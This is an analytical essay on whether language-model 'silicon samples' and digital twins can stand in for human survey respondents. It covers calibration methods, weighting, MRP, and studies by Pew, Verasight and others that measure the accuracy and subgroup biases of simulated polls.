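Heartland Forward's campaign needed figures for both the level of public opinion and changes in it. In its July survey, the share of voters who thought maternal health needed to improve rose by 9 points after they heard some facts. A model might well have predicted which facts would change opinions most. But the claim that reached Axios readers in March, that a majority of people trust their doctors and nurses, was about a level, and a model's success at predicting experiments is only weak evidence for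 such a claim. Recht calls the accuracy of Vivalt's forecasts surprising but still objects to silicon sampling, because he thinks the academic disagreement is about measurement.

### Why a good track record isn't enough

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers justify using simulated participants. Researchers often show that a model reproduces some known human results, then trust it on related questions where no human results exist. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and her co-authors think this is acceptable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

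These researchers give two conditions for treating a model's answers as if people had given them. The model must not have seen the test questions in training, or its score will overstate how well it does on new ones. This is hard to check because the companies behind the most capable models rarely publish their training data. The model's errors must also leave the quantity of interest unchanged, which is stricter than requiring high accuracy.

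Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a measure, and a model estimates 63 and 37 percent. If the parties are equally large, the model's overall figure of 50 percent is correct. But its gap between the parties is 26 points instead of 20, so anyone studying polarisation would overestimate it by 30 percent. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate, but when researchers used those labels in a statistical analysis, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

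In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) found a similar danger in models that predict behaviour from descriptions of psychological tasks. Under new experimental conditions, the predictions were sometimes wildly wrong or even reversed the true relationship, and standard validation hadn't revealed the problem. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher would already need to know the human answer to be sure that a model's errors did no harm.

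These researchers see less risk in using simulation to choose which ideas to test on people, though the method of choosing still matters. They cite a replication of 156 experiments by Cui, Li and Zhou, in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where the human studies had found none. If 10 out of 100 ideas work, a simulation with those rates would approve 8 of the 10 and 75 of the other 90. About one in ten of the approved ideas would work, the same proportion as before the screening.

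Those are the highest rates across several models, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Statistical significance is a poor filter for simulated results, because anyone can make a trivial difference significant by adding synthetic respondents. Ranking ideas by predicted effect and testing the top few on people makes better use of Ashokkumar and colleagues' findings.

### Combining interviews with predictions

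To draw conclusions about the public, Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, the technique that Recht describes for surveys. The model predicts answers for the people interviewed and for a much larger set of profiles that represent the population. Researchers then calculate the average gap between real and predicted answers among the people interviewed, and use it to correct the model's average for the profiles. If the model predicts 70 percent agreement in both groups, but only 62 percent of the 500 people interviewed agree, researchers subtract the 8-point gap and estimate that 62 percent of the public agrees.

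In this case the model hasn't changed the result, but it does when the sample is unbalanced by chance. If the model had predicted 74 percent for those 500 people and 70 percent for the population, the sample would appear to contain too many people likely to agree. The gap would be minus 12 points, and the estimate would fall to 58 percent.

How far to trust such an adjustment depends on how good the predictions are. A refined version of the method multiplies the adjustment by a number, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

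estimate = average real answer − λ × (average prediction for the sample − average prediction for all the profiles)

Setting λ to 1 makes the full adjustment, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out. If there are very many profiles and the predictions vary as much as the answers do, the best λ equals the correlation, *r*, between predictions and answers. With λ at 0.5, the adjustment in the unbalanced example is 2 points instead of 4, and the estimate is 60 percent.

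The gain in precision follows from the same correlation. The predictions account for a share r² of the variation in people's answers, so the interviews only have to average out the rest:

effective sample size = n / (1 − r²)

With 500 interviews and a correlation of 0.5, that is 500 / 0.75, or about 667. The margin of error around 62 percent shrinks from 4.3 points to 3.7. Other correlations give these results:

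| Correlation between predictions and answers | What 500 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 570 |
| 0.5 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 |

This correlation is between each person's predicted answer and their real one. It is much harder to raise than the 0.85 correlation for experiments, which compares group averages. Hullman and colleagues report that in a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones made the sample equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. An application to two large social surveys increased the effective sample size by up to 14 percent. Both gains imply a correlation of about 0.35.

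### Are the people still doing all the work?

Hullman and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that researchers still need a human sample. Once researchers have interviewed enough people to measure the model's bias reliably, the interviews alone might serve them just as well. If the bias estimate is based on too few people, it will be unstable, and no method guarantees a correct answer from a single sample.

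They reply that the extra precision can still matter where the stakes are high and money is short, as in trials of health interventions. Whether it is worth having depends on what interviews cost. At $30 each, the 167 extra interviews in the example would have cost about $5,000, and the roughly 70 that current results suggest would have cost about $2,100. Simulation might be worthwhile for a researcher who studies patients with a rare disease and pays far more to reach each one, but not for a firm with a cheap opt-in sample.

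In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) describe software they wrote to help researchers divide a budget between human data and language model predictions. They call it unreliable to replace people with predictions.

Better models could increase the savings. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from past experiments, which improved their predictions for studies outside the training data. Accuracy probably has a ceiling, though, because people often answer the same question differently on different days. When Park and colleagues gave their interview-based agents a far more capable model, accuracy barely rose.

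Calibration also can't fix unrepresentative samples, the problem that made pollsters look for substitutes. It assumes that the people interviewed represent the population, at least after weighting. If they don't, the method will correct the model towards the wrong figure. It can therefore make a good survey somewhat cheaper, but it can't remove the need for one.

The complaint is weaker before any survey exists. Someone with 40 draft messages and money to test five has to choose 35 to discard, and without a simulation would usually rely on a colleague's hunch.

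### Simulated focus groups

In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) set out rules for that kind of choice in political campaigns. The rules cover focus groups, in which typically six to ten people discuss a topic while researchers watch. The researchers begin by asking what the party wants from the focus group.

If the party wants to understand how voters make sense of politics, Novelli and colleagues rule out simulation altogether. A group discussion held for this purpose needs to show how people influence one another, including when they fall silent or change their minds. Language models tend to agree and to drift out of character. In one experiment that Novelli and colleagues cite, simulated partisans from opposing camps kept reverting to the model's default social norms. In another, the simulated participants repeated themselves and soon stopped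 producing new ideas. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Karpas in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026) that models imitate average behaviour well but are bad at imitating outliers, who can shift other people's opinions.

If the party only wants to choose between messages, the rules depend on the cost of being wrong:

| What is at stake | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning | Drawing up a shortlist | Prompted personas, or personas built from voter data |
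| A limited, reversible decision | Drafting answers to common questions | A simulation built from voter data, plus a quick check with people |
| A costly or far-reaching decision | Paid advertising | A simulation corrected by people, then real focus groups or experiments |

In their example, a party has three messages for swing voters. Simulations built from survey data rank message A first, though with doubts about its credibility, and message C last. The party then puts the question to three groups of real voters before investing further.

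The rules are sensible, but they protect a campaign better against bad messages that do well in the simulation than against good ones that do poorly. Nobody will find out that message C would have won unless the party occasionally also tests a rejected message on people. Novelli and colleagues also worry about "results shopping", in which a faction reruns the simulation until it gets the answer it wants. Real focus groups are open to similar abuse, but they take weeks to organise, which limits how often a faction can repeat them.

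Novelli and colleagues also worry that campaigns which habitually use the faster tool will forget how to listen to voters. A critic could say the same of calculators and satellite navigation, but they answer that telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm takes judgement, which needs sustained practice and can't be rebuilt in the middle of an election. They draw on decades of research into automation and skill, but the loss they describe in political parties is still a prediction. They accept that a party which could never afford focus groups may gain more than it loses.

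### Agents that read the news

Berger, Schneier and colleagues are more hopeful in *Using AI for Political Polling*, an essay for Harvard's Ash Center. They describe experiments in which GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, matched human answers fairly well on subjects such as abortion and the Supreme Court but failed on American intervention in Ukraine. The simulated liberals mostly opposed intervention, comparing it to the Iraq war, and the simulated conservatives supported it, which was the reverse of real opinion. The human respondents had answered after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, but the model's training data ended in September 2021.

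The authors' remedy is to have each agent look up current news from the outlets a person of its type would follow before it answers. The closest test so far is discouraging, since the answers converged when Morris and colleagues added a news briefing to their prompts. Giving each agent different sources might avoid that. But an agent can't learn from news of an invasion how Republicans will feel about it a few months later. It could learn that from published polls, but then it would depend on somebody else's interviews.

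Berger and colleagues expect agents to work best alongside human polls. Today people fill in the surveys and computers fill the gaps, but Berger and colleagues think a model will come to answer most questions, with people answering those on which it is uncertain. This requires the model's uncertainty to be high when its answers are likely to be wrong. On Ukraine, GPT-3.5 had no information that anything had changed, so there was no particular reason for it to flag its answers as uncertain. A company using such a system could guard against this by also sending a random selection of questions to a human panel, including ones on which the model seemed certain.

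## Whether a simulated answer can count as a measurement of opinion

Researchers who use interviews to correct a model's predictions treat the interviews as the standard. Defenders of silicon sampling can question that standard, since polls depend on models too. Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a simulation measures opinion, because a good forecast may be closer to the truth than a bad measurement.

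### How much of a poll is a model

In September 2026, G. Elliott Morris argued in his newsletter, Strength In Numbers, that polls are models. He places polls on a spectrum. At one end, pollsters select people so carefully that their answers need little adjustment. At the other, pollsters take whoever is available, such as shoppers at a grocery store, and adjust the sample until it resembles the population. Falling response rates have pushed nearly all pollsters towards the second end, including Pew and the New York Times/Siena poll. Pew weights on about a dozen variables, while Times/Siena uses energy balancing, which weights the sample to make its whole mix of traits resemble the population's. Morris guesses that polls are now at least 50 or 60 percent model.

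He uses his own surveys as an example. From May to July 2026, they gave Democrats a 7.1-point lead in voting intentions for Congress when he weighted respondents' party loyalties to a three-year average of Pew's figures. With Pew's 2026 figures alone, the lead was 7.9 points. Other defensible ways of matching the parties gave leads of 8.7 and 9.2 points.

In an exercise from 2016, several analysts worked on one set of interviews. Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave four teams the raw data from a poll of 867 Florida voters and compared their estimates with his own pollster's. Andrew Gelman's *Trump +1 in Florida* (2016), written by a member of one team, lists the results:

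| Analysts | Estimated lead |
|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton +4 |
| Franklin | Clinton +3 |
| Ruffini | Clinton +1 |
| New York Times/Siena | Clinton +1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | Trump +1 |

HuffPost attributed the differences to how each team decided who was likely to vote. Gelman gives another reason for his own team's result. His team adjusted for party registration, and the sample contained more registered Democrats than he would have expected.

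Recht links to this exercise when he writes that different models can move an estimate far outside the reported margin of error. The Florida results don't support that claim. With 867 respondents, the margin is about 3.3 points for one candidate's share and roughly 6.5 for the lead, because a vote that one candidate loses often goes to the other. All five estimates are within 5 points of each other. Gelman calculates a standard deviation of about 2 points for the lead, or 1 point for each candidate's share. If the analysts' choices add a separate error of that size, the margin on the lead rises from about 6.5 points to 7.6.

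Wisconsin's August 2026 primary is a better example for Recht. The final polling average had Francesca Hong ahead by 20 points, but she lost by about 1. Morris obtained one pollster's interviews, which missed the margin by about 24 points before any re-weighting. When he weighted them to match the people who vote in August primaries, the error fell to about 10 points. Weighting on ideology as well moved Hong's lead by about 11 points.

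### What weighting can't do

The usual defence of polls is that weighting adjusts answers people gave, while simulation supplies answers nobody gave. Those real answers limit the results a pollster can get by weighting. If 70 percent of the graduates in a sample favour a law and 40 percent of the others do, no weighting by education can put support below 40 percent or above 70. A simulated poll isn't limited in this way, because it has no human answers to that question.

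The interviews also stay on file, so other people can reanalyse them, as Morris did in Wisconsin. Anyone can rerun a simulation with a different prompt, but if the two runs disagree, there are no answers from people to show which is more accurate.

Weighting a poll also attributes opinions to people nobody interviewed, so the line between measurement and simulation isn't quite clean. A pollster who counts one rural man as three people is assuming that two others, who never answered, agree with him. Peter Enns and Joey Marshall of Verasight, whose report Morris discusses, point out that if the less-educated people who take part in a survey are unusually interested in politics, giving them more weight increases the influence of unusual people. But weighting takes the missing opinions from somebody who answered the same question in the same week, which a language model can't do.

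Morris sees no conflict between calling polls models and rejecting simulated ones. He thinks a well-conducted poll is the only way to measure what Americans want from their government. He also cites a 2018 Pew finding that even the best adjustment procedure removed only about 30 percent of a sample's original bias, so modelling is a poor substitute for good answers.

### Recht's distinction between measurement and forecast

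In a post of 29 October 2026, Recht asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. He says a measurement has to concern something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast concerns an outcome that hasn't happened yet. He praises language models only for forecasting. A pollster could probably throw away the interviews, keep the predictive model and forecast an election well, he writes, "but it is not a measurement". The academic dispute about measurement is partly about construct validity, which is whether a number represents what it is supposed to represent.

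He criticises ordinary polls almost as strongly. He considers the share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today much less real than a count of ballots, and Recht had complained the day before about polls passed off as measurements of behaviour in "an imaginary election". He thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained what it means to measure public opinion, a century after the journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that the public had coherent views on most public affairs.

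In Heartland Forward's July survey, some voters changed their answers after hearing a few facts. Both sets of results summarise honest answers from the same people, and it isn't obvious which set is the public's opinion.

But if polls have no well-defined thing to measure, it is hard to fault a simulation for failing to measure it. Recht faces this problem himself when he mentions Pew's finding that digital twins and real panel members answered differently, then asks which is right.

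Recht's companion post to the Times essay, republished as Theory of Computing Report's *Unreal Is Here* (2026), offers a way out by separating summary from measurement and prediction. A summary claims only that a certain number of the people asked said yes, which is true whatever public opinion turns out to be. Weatherby and Recht's principle that a poll needs people rests mostly on this claim. A silicon sample can't support even that, since it summarises a model's output. But few readers care what 1,001 strangers said unless it reveals something about everyone else, and to draw that inference a pollster needs the assumptions that Recht distrusts.

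Recht doesn't reject every use of silicon samples. In *Limits to Simulated Growth* (2026), he reports that most people in his seminar were comfortable with using them in a prediction system, provided somebody then tests it. For example, a company might have a model label examples while pretending to be a plumber and then a schoolteacher, and train a recommendation system on the labels. If the system works for real users, it doesn't matter whether the model resembles a real plumber.

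Recht worries that people who play with a convincing simulation come to trust it as a way of understanding society. His precedent is Jay Forrester, an engineer who argued in 1971 that policymakers always rely on some model and that a computer model at least sets out its assumptions. In Forrester's simulations, low-cost housing was partly responsible for urban decline, a result that Recht suggests matched Forrester's politics. A silicon sample lacks even the advantage Forrester claimed for computer models, because nobody can list the assumptions inside a large language model.

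### A working test

A simpler idea of measurement avoids some of these difficulties. A thermometer needs calibration, which is a kind of model, and it may be 3 degrees off, but its reading rises when the room gets warmer. A table of average July temperatures might be more accurate on most days, but it gives the same figure in a heatwave.

The equivalent test for opinion is whether a method could register a change that no text has yet recorded. Suppose support for a law rises by 10 points this week and nobody has written about it. If the people who take part in surveys have changed their minds as much as everyone else, the results should move by about this much:

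| Method | Change in the result |
|---|---|
| Weighted poll | 10 points |
| Poll in which 5 percent skip the question and the pollster fills the gaps from similar respondents | 10 points |
| Interviews used to correct a model's predictions | 10 points |
| Poll in which a quarter of the respondents are synthetic | 7.5 points |
| District estimate with 11 local interviews, if only that district changes | about 1 point |
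| Digital twins or a silicon sample | 0 points |

Statisticians usually fill in skipped survey questions by multiple imputation. They find respondents who resemble the person who skipped the question, copy one of their answers, and repeat the process several times to show how uncertain the guess is. The filled-in answers reflect the change in opinion because the respondents they are copied from have changed too. If a language model filled the same gaps from personas alone, the result would move by 9.5 points.

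Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches on more than 5 million filled-in answers. In the main tests, they took samples of 500 people, deleted half the answers to one question and used each method to fill them in. Then they estimated how strongly that opinion was associated with political ideology, and checked whether the 95 percent confidence interval contained the figure from the full data. When the deletions were random, it did so 96 percent of the time with the standard method. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the rate was 76 percent using personas alone and 91 percent when the prompt included the answers of ten similar respondents, so much of the improvement came from other people's answers. The best language model approach only matched the statistical methods and used hundreds of times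 as much computing power. Commercial models might do better than the open ones in the study.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, looked at larger gaps. They trained a model on the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, combining a language model's representation of each question with survey information about each respondent and year. The model was good at estimating answers to a question for years when that question was left out of the survey, and could reconstruct the rise in support for same-sex marriage. Its performance was modest on questions that had never been in the survey. For a missing year, the model can draw on real answers to the same question from earlier or later years. Even so, the reconstruction would probably miss a sudden swing that reversed within the year, unless the swing also appeared in people's answers to other questions.

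**The district estimate.** A national survey of 5,000 people includes about 11 in each of the 435 congressional districts. On their own, 11 answers have a margin of error of about 30 points. MRP, the technique whose results Silver Bulletin leaves out, therefore combines them with the answers of similar people elsewhere and with census counts of who lives in the district. In a simple version, the weight on the local answers is:

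local weight = n / (n + k)

Here *n* is the number of local interviews, and *k* is the variance of individual answers divided by the variance between districts that remains after allowing for who lives there. For an evenly split question on which similar districts typically differ by 5 points, *k* is 0.25 / 0.0025, or 100. In a district with 11 interviews, the local weight is 11/111, or about 10 percent, so a change of 10 points in that district alone moves its estimate by about 1 point.

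If opinion changes across the whole country, the estimate changes too. MRP can therefore measure national opinion while mostly forecasting how one district differs from it. In his companion post, Recht says that polls using MRP already put a good deal of "simulated reality" into their results. That is a fair description of the estimate for a single district with few interviews.

A digital twin's answer is a forecast of what one identifiable person would say. It looks more like a measurement than a persona's answer does, because the twin's maker started from that person's real answers, but those answers date from the day of the interview and concern other questions. If the person has since come to dislike a new law, the twin's answer will not change. The maker can check the forecast by asking the person, and Kim and Lee's modest results on unasked questions are a reason to do so.

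AI agents made up 23 percent of the sample in the Public Sentiment Institute's March survey. Because their predictions are fixed, the survey would register only 7.7 points of a 10-point change in people's answers. It does measure opinion, but it understates the change. Statistical calibration avoids this because it uses the model's predictions only to adjust the interview results, so the estimate reflects the full change.

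### When polls fail the test

The first row of the table overrates some polls. If people who change their minds also stop answering surveys, a poll will miss the change. The American National Election Study had a response rate of 36.7 percent in 2020, far above that of commercial polls, and still put Joe Biden 11.2 points ahead in an election he won by 4.5. According to Strength In Numbers, the study's researchers found that Trump supporters were less likely to take part, even after allowing for demographic and geographic differences.

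Weighting can also remove a real change from a poll's results. Suppose half the voters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and 90 percent of each group vote for their own party. The Democrats will get 50 percent of the vote. If enough Republicans become Democrats to make the split 55 to 45, the Democratic vote rises to 54 percent. A pollster who still weights the sample to equal numbers of each party will report 50. Morris's use of a three-year average for party loyalties carries a milder form of this risk, which may be why the Democratic lead in his results grew when he switched to the 2026 figures.

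A poll that relies on an outdated benchmark is therefore partly like a simulation, and to that extent Recht's complaint that surveys reflect what experts believe is justified. But the mistake is easier to repair in a poll, because the data still include the answers of the people who switched parties, and a second analyst can find them. Morris recommends that pollsters publish the results of several reasonable weightings, which would reveal such a problem sooner.

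Passing the test doesn't make a poll good. Somebody who questions 20 friends every week could detect a change in their opinions and still be wildly wrong about the country's.

### Systems that read the news

A company's agents could change their answers as they read each day's news, but as the example of Ukraine showed, they would still be guessing at people's reactions. They could also read published polls, but those results come from interviews that someone else conducted. Posts in which people give their own views are closer to a measurement, because they change when the writers change their minds. However, the people who post aren't a cross-section of the public, and Kim and Lee argue that researchers can't rely on such data without checking it against surveys. Posts also don't show changes of opinion among people who keep their views to themselves.

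In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) examined how language models responded as the 2024 presidential campaign changed. The models had been asked almost daily to predict how voters would rate the candidates in exit polls. All nine systems that could be compared predicted higher favourability for Kamala Harris than the five benchmark polls showed. The middle prediction was about 60 percent, some 10 to 15 points above the polls. Internet access made the answers change more often but didn't make them consistently more accurate. GPT-4o gave the same figure for Donald Trump throughout.

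Opinions of Trump may have barely changed, so that last result isn't necessarily a fault. The models are also two years old, and they predicted totals directly instead of simulating individual voters. Still, the systems with internet access could have looked up the polls, and reading current material didn't remove their bias.

*Debiasing International Attitudes* (2025) tested a more elaborate system, in which simulated Americans read dated news and updated their views of China over 21 years. With methods to reduce the models' bias, their views came substantially closer to the trend in real surveys. But the design assumes that everyone follows the news and forms an opinion, so it leaves out the people whose reactions are hardest to infer from the news. The trend was also in the past, so the models could have learned about it in training.

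A stricter trial would test whether the simulation can predict changes in opinion. Researchers would put the same questions to a probability panel before and after a major event, and the simulation's owner would submit a forecast of each change before seeing the second set of answers. With 1,000 people in each round, the margin of error on a change is about 4.4 points, so the trial would need many questions, including some on which opinion moved a long way. The forecasts would have to beat a prediction of no change. Even then, a success might only show that the public had reacted as commentators expected, so the most informative questions would be those on which the public reacted differently.

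## How closely simulated answers match real ones

A simulation that only forecasts opinion could still be useful if its forecasts are accurate. On 30 September 2026 Pew published an experiment in which six of its researchers used digital twins to try to reproduce the results of high-quality polls. In the title of the main report, Smith and five colleagues answer the question of whether AI can stand in for human survey-takers with "Not Really". The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The researchers also examined topical questions, factual knowledge and how the results change with the AI model.

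In a Verasight study from June 2026, Morris and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 16 questions for 1,000 personas, then compared the totals with about 15,000 interviews that Verasight had conducted between May 2025 and March 2026. The simulation was off by 6.6 points on average. It came within 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump and 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress, but missed by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about January's American air strikes on Venezuela.

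### What an average error means

Each of these figures is an average over a question's answer options, so it can be smaller than the error a reader would notice. Suppose 40 percent of people approve of a president, 55 percent disapprove and 5 percent don't know. A simulation that gives 46, 49 and 5 percent is 6 points off on both approval and disapproval, but its average error is 4 points because it got the "don't knows" right.

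Every synthetic respondent in the wrong category makes one option too large and another too small. The smallest share of respondents who would have to change their answers to match the human results is therefore:

share to move = number of options × average error / 2

In the example, that is 3 × 4 / 2, or 6 percent. Applied to some of Verasight's questions, the formula gives:

| Question | Options | Average error | Share to move |
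|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Whether the Iran operation is a good use of money | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Choices about the federal budget | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Considering a candidate from a new party | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| How much people had heard about the Venezuela strikes | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

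On the first two questions, the simulation was about as accurate as an ordinary poll. A random sample of 1,000 people would miss the true percentage for each option by roughly 1 point through chance alone, and real polls also have other errors. Morris and colleagues, who had expected little from the method after their earlier tests, call the result "genuinely impressive".

The benchmark made the simulation's task a little easier. Verasight pooled ten surveys, so on a question it asked repeatedly, the simulation only had to match an average over several months, not opinion in a particular week. The model was not given the answers it was supposed to predict, but Verasight weighted the personas to match the political make-up found in the same interviews, so the simulation started with the benchmark's own balance of Republicans and Democrats. Someone simulating a country without good polls would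 have to guess that balance.

### Questions that party loyalty can't answer

The results don't quite fit Verasight's summary of the study, which is that simulation works only on "the questions everyone already polls". Pollsters have asked about deportation for years, yet the simulation was 9.2 points off. It did much better on the military operation in Iran and on making immigration easier for high-skilled workers (4.1 points off), though both have been polled far less often than the president's approval.

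Morris and colleagues give a better explanation in the body of the study. They write that party, ideology and past vote capture over 95 percent of the variation in presidential approval and voting intentions. A model given those three facts about a person needs little else to predict these answers. Opinion on the Iran operation probably follows party too, even though the subject is newer. Party is much less useful for predicting whether someone would consider a candidate from a new party, or which of several unpleasant budget choices they would accept.

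An earlier Verasight test was mostly about subjects other than politics. In December 2025, Morris and Leff asked 2,000 adults about health care, education, technology and other topics, and had GPT-5.2 simulate the answers. Across 52 questions with 305 answer options in total, the average error was 14.5 percentage points per option. With about six options per question, an average of at least 43 percent of the synthetic respondents would have had to change their answers to match the real results.

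An error of 14.5 points is a very poor result. Suppose people divide 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3 percent among six options. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and gave every option an equal share would be off by 10.6 points on average. The real distributions may have been more lopsided, which would make equal shares a worse guess, but the simulation method isn't clearly better than guessing equal shares.

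Simulated answers to questions that let people tick several options were so inaccurate that Verasight left those questions out of its main analysis. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* plots the options chosen by more than 5 percent of people but fewer than 1 percent of synthetic respondents. A company using the simulation to look for its customers' unmet needs could miss some of those needs entirely.

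Most of Heartland Forward's questions about maternal health resemble the questions in this test more than they resemble a question about presidential approval. Health care was among the subjects with large errors. Aaru's system is different from Verasight's, so its errors may have been smaller, but a good result on Trump approval doesn't show that a simulation can also accurately estimate how many people trust nurses.

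*Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* describes a 2025 proof-of-concept study of Chilean survey data in which simulated answers matched real ones very closely on certain measures of trust. But accuracy varied substantially between questions and between demographic groups, and the researchers wanted more calibration and testing. The study doesn't validate Aaru's figure for trust in American physicians, since the close matches were only on some trust questions in Chile.

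Morris and colleagues found one way to improve the results on recent events. They had the model research a question and estimate the national answer directly, then adjusted all the personas' probabilities so that their average fell halfway between the original average and this estimate. If the personas averaged 60 percent support and the direct estimate was 50 percent, the adjusted result would be 55 percent. This helps when the direct estimate is good, but it makes the result depend less on the personas. If the research turns up a published poll on the same question, the adjusted result is partly copied from that poll.

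### Errors in subgroups

A simulated poll can get the overall result right even when many individual answers are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. In Verasight's first test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly predicted that about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him. If 55 percent of the sample disapproved, those mistakes alone would have raised simulated approval by 11 points. The overall result was only about 4 points off because other mistakes went in the opposite direction.

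Such errors become visible when a researcher divides the sample into groups. In the June study, the errors by race and age were mostly in the high single digits, and those by education ranged from 7.6 to 9.6 points. The errors by party were larger, at 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. In a human poll, by contrast, the results for Republicans and Democrats are among the most reliable because those groups are so large.

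The first test is well known for an error of 30 points in the smallest groups, a figure critics of simulation like to quote. Much of that gap could come from sampling error in the human survey. The survey covered 1,500 adults, so a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have contributed about 15 people, and the margin of error for 15 people is 25 points.

The result for Black respondents is harder to dismiss. FlowingData quotes an error of up to 15 points on their disapproval of Trump. If Black adults made up 12 percent of the sample, there were about 180 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. Pew, which interviews many more people, also found large errors for Black adults.

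Accuracy falls further for unusual combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. This is a problem for companies that sell simulation as a way to reach people who rarely answer surveys. A model learns most about the people who appear most often in its training text, and people who are hard to survey may also appear there less often.

### Do simulations exaggerate group differences or flatten them?

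Pew and Verasight appear to disagree about how simulated answers go wrong for subgroups. Smith reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Morris and colleagues found that their simulation pulled every party group towards an even split, with Republicans not conservative enough and Democrats not liberal enough.

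Pew's finding is about demographic groups, while Verasight's applies only to party. Morris and colleagues remark on this themselves, noting that the simulation readily showed how heavily Black voters, young people and college graduates lean towards the Democrats. They call the contrast paradoxical, but their way of building personas suggests an explanation.

Verasight guessed each persona's party and past vote with separate statistical models, both based on demographics and location. If the vote model doesn't use the guessed party, the simulation will contain far too many Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris and Democrats who voted for Trump.

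Take an invented demographic group in which 60 percent are Republicans, 40 percent are Democrats and 60 percent voted for Trump. Suppose a language model gives a Republican a 95 percent chance of approving of Trump if the persona voted for him and 40 percent if not. For a Democrat the chances are 60 and 5 percent. The results would be:

| | Votes that fit party, as among real people | Votes guessed separately |
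|---|---|---|
| Republicans who voted for Trump | 95% | 60% |
| Democrats who voted for Trump | 7.5% | 60% |
| Approval among Republicans | 92% | 73% |
| Approval among Democrats | 9% | 38% |
| Approval in the whole group | 59% | 59% |

Both parties move towards the middle while the result for the demographic group stays the same, which is the pattern Verasight found. In this example, the pattern comes from the strange personas, for which the language model gave sensible answers. Verasight even prompted the model to consider whether a persona's vote confirms or complicates its party affiliation.

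Verasight could check this explanation by rerunning the test with personas copied from real respondents, so that each persona's party and vote come from the same person. Until then, the explanation is likely but unconfirmed. It also casts doubt on the company's estimate of where its errors came from. Morris and colleagues found that the guessed traits differed from the real distribution by 3.6 points, subtracted this from the total error of 6.6, and attributed the remaining 3.0 to the language model. But an error in the share of Republicans doesn't carry over in full to every other question. If a simulation has 3.6 points too many Republicans and 3.6 points too few Democrats, and the parties are 60 points apart on some policy, the result for that policy moves by 2.2 points.

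How researchers collect the answers probably matters too. In its June study, Verasight asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer. In Verasight's first study, the model had to give one answer per persona, and on a question about housing it exaggerated both sides. If a method always takes the most likely answer, a 30-point gap between a group that is 65 percent in favour and one that is 35 percent in favour becomes 100 points. Such a method would naturally produce nearly universal answers like those Pew found.

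Verasight's evidence suggests that the choice of AI model matters less, since GPT-5.4 and its smaller version did about equally well and averaging in Anthropic's Claude changed little. But these comparisons don't settle the matter, because average error measures the size of the errors and not their direction. If 64 percent of a group support a law, simulated figures of 50 and 78 percent are both 14 points off, but the first makes the group look evenly split and the second exaggerates its support.

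A better measure would divide the simulated gap between two groups by the real gap. A ratio above 1 would mean the simulation exaggerates the gap, and a ratio below 1 would mean it flattens it. If Pew and Verasight both published this ratio for party and for race, readers could see whether their findings still conflicted. Based on what they have published so far, the most convincing explanation for the conflict is that they used different methods, and neither finding establishes a general rule about language models.

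### Too little variety

Simulated polls that exaggerate differences between groups usually also overstate agreement within them. In May, before publishing its own experiment, Pew Research Center summarised earlier studies as showing that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement in public opinion.

A simulation may therefore get every average right and still mislead anyone who wants to know which opinions go together. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) showed this with an early version of ChatGPT in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They had it play respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. ChatGPT's average ratings were close to the human ones, but its individual ratings varied less from person to person.

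The researchers then used both sets of answers to estimate relationships, such as how ratings change with a person's traits. In 48 percent of cases the synthetic estimate differed significantly from the human one, and in nearly a third of those, or about 15 percent of all cases, it pointed in the opposite direction. A second human sample would also have produced some significant differences by chance, perhaps 5 percent at the usual threshold, but very few reversals. The model is now obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but it's still true that matching averages don't guarantee matching relationships.

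A newer study, Barrie and Cerina's *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (2026), compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. One of its measures of how beliefs fit together is the share of the variation in the answers that a single underlying dimension can explain. If everyone's views on taxes, guns and abortion followed from their place on one left-right scale, that share would be very high. Among real people it's lower, since many hold combinations of views that no party offers.

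As the title indicates, the synthetic personas didn't reproduce this structure. That might not matter to a campaign that only wants to know how many voters support a policy, but it would matter a great deal to one looking for voters it has a chance of persuading because they agree with it on one issue and with its opponents on another.

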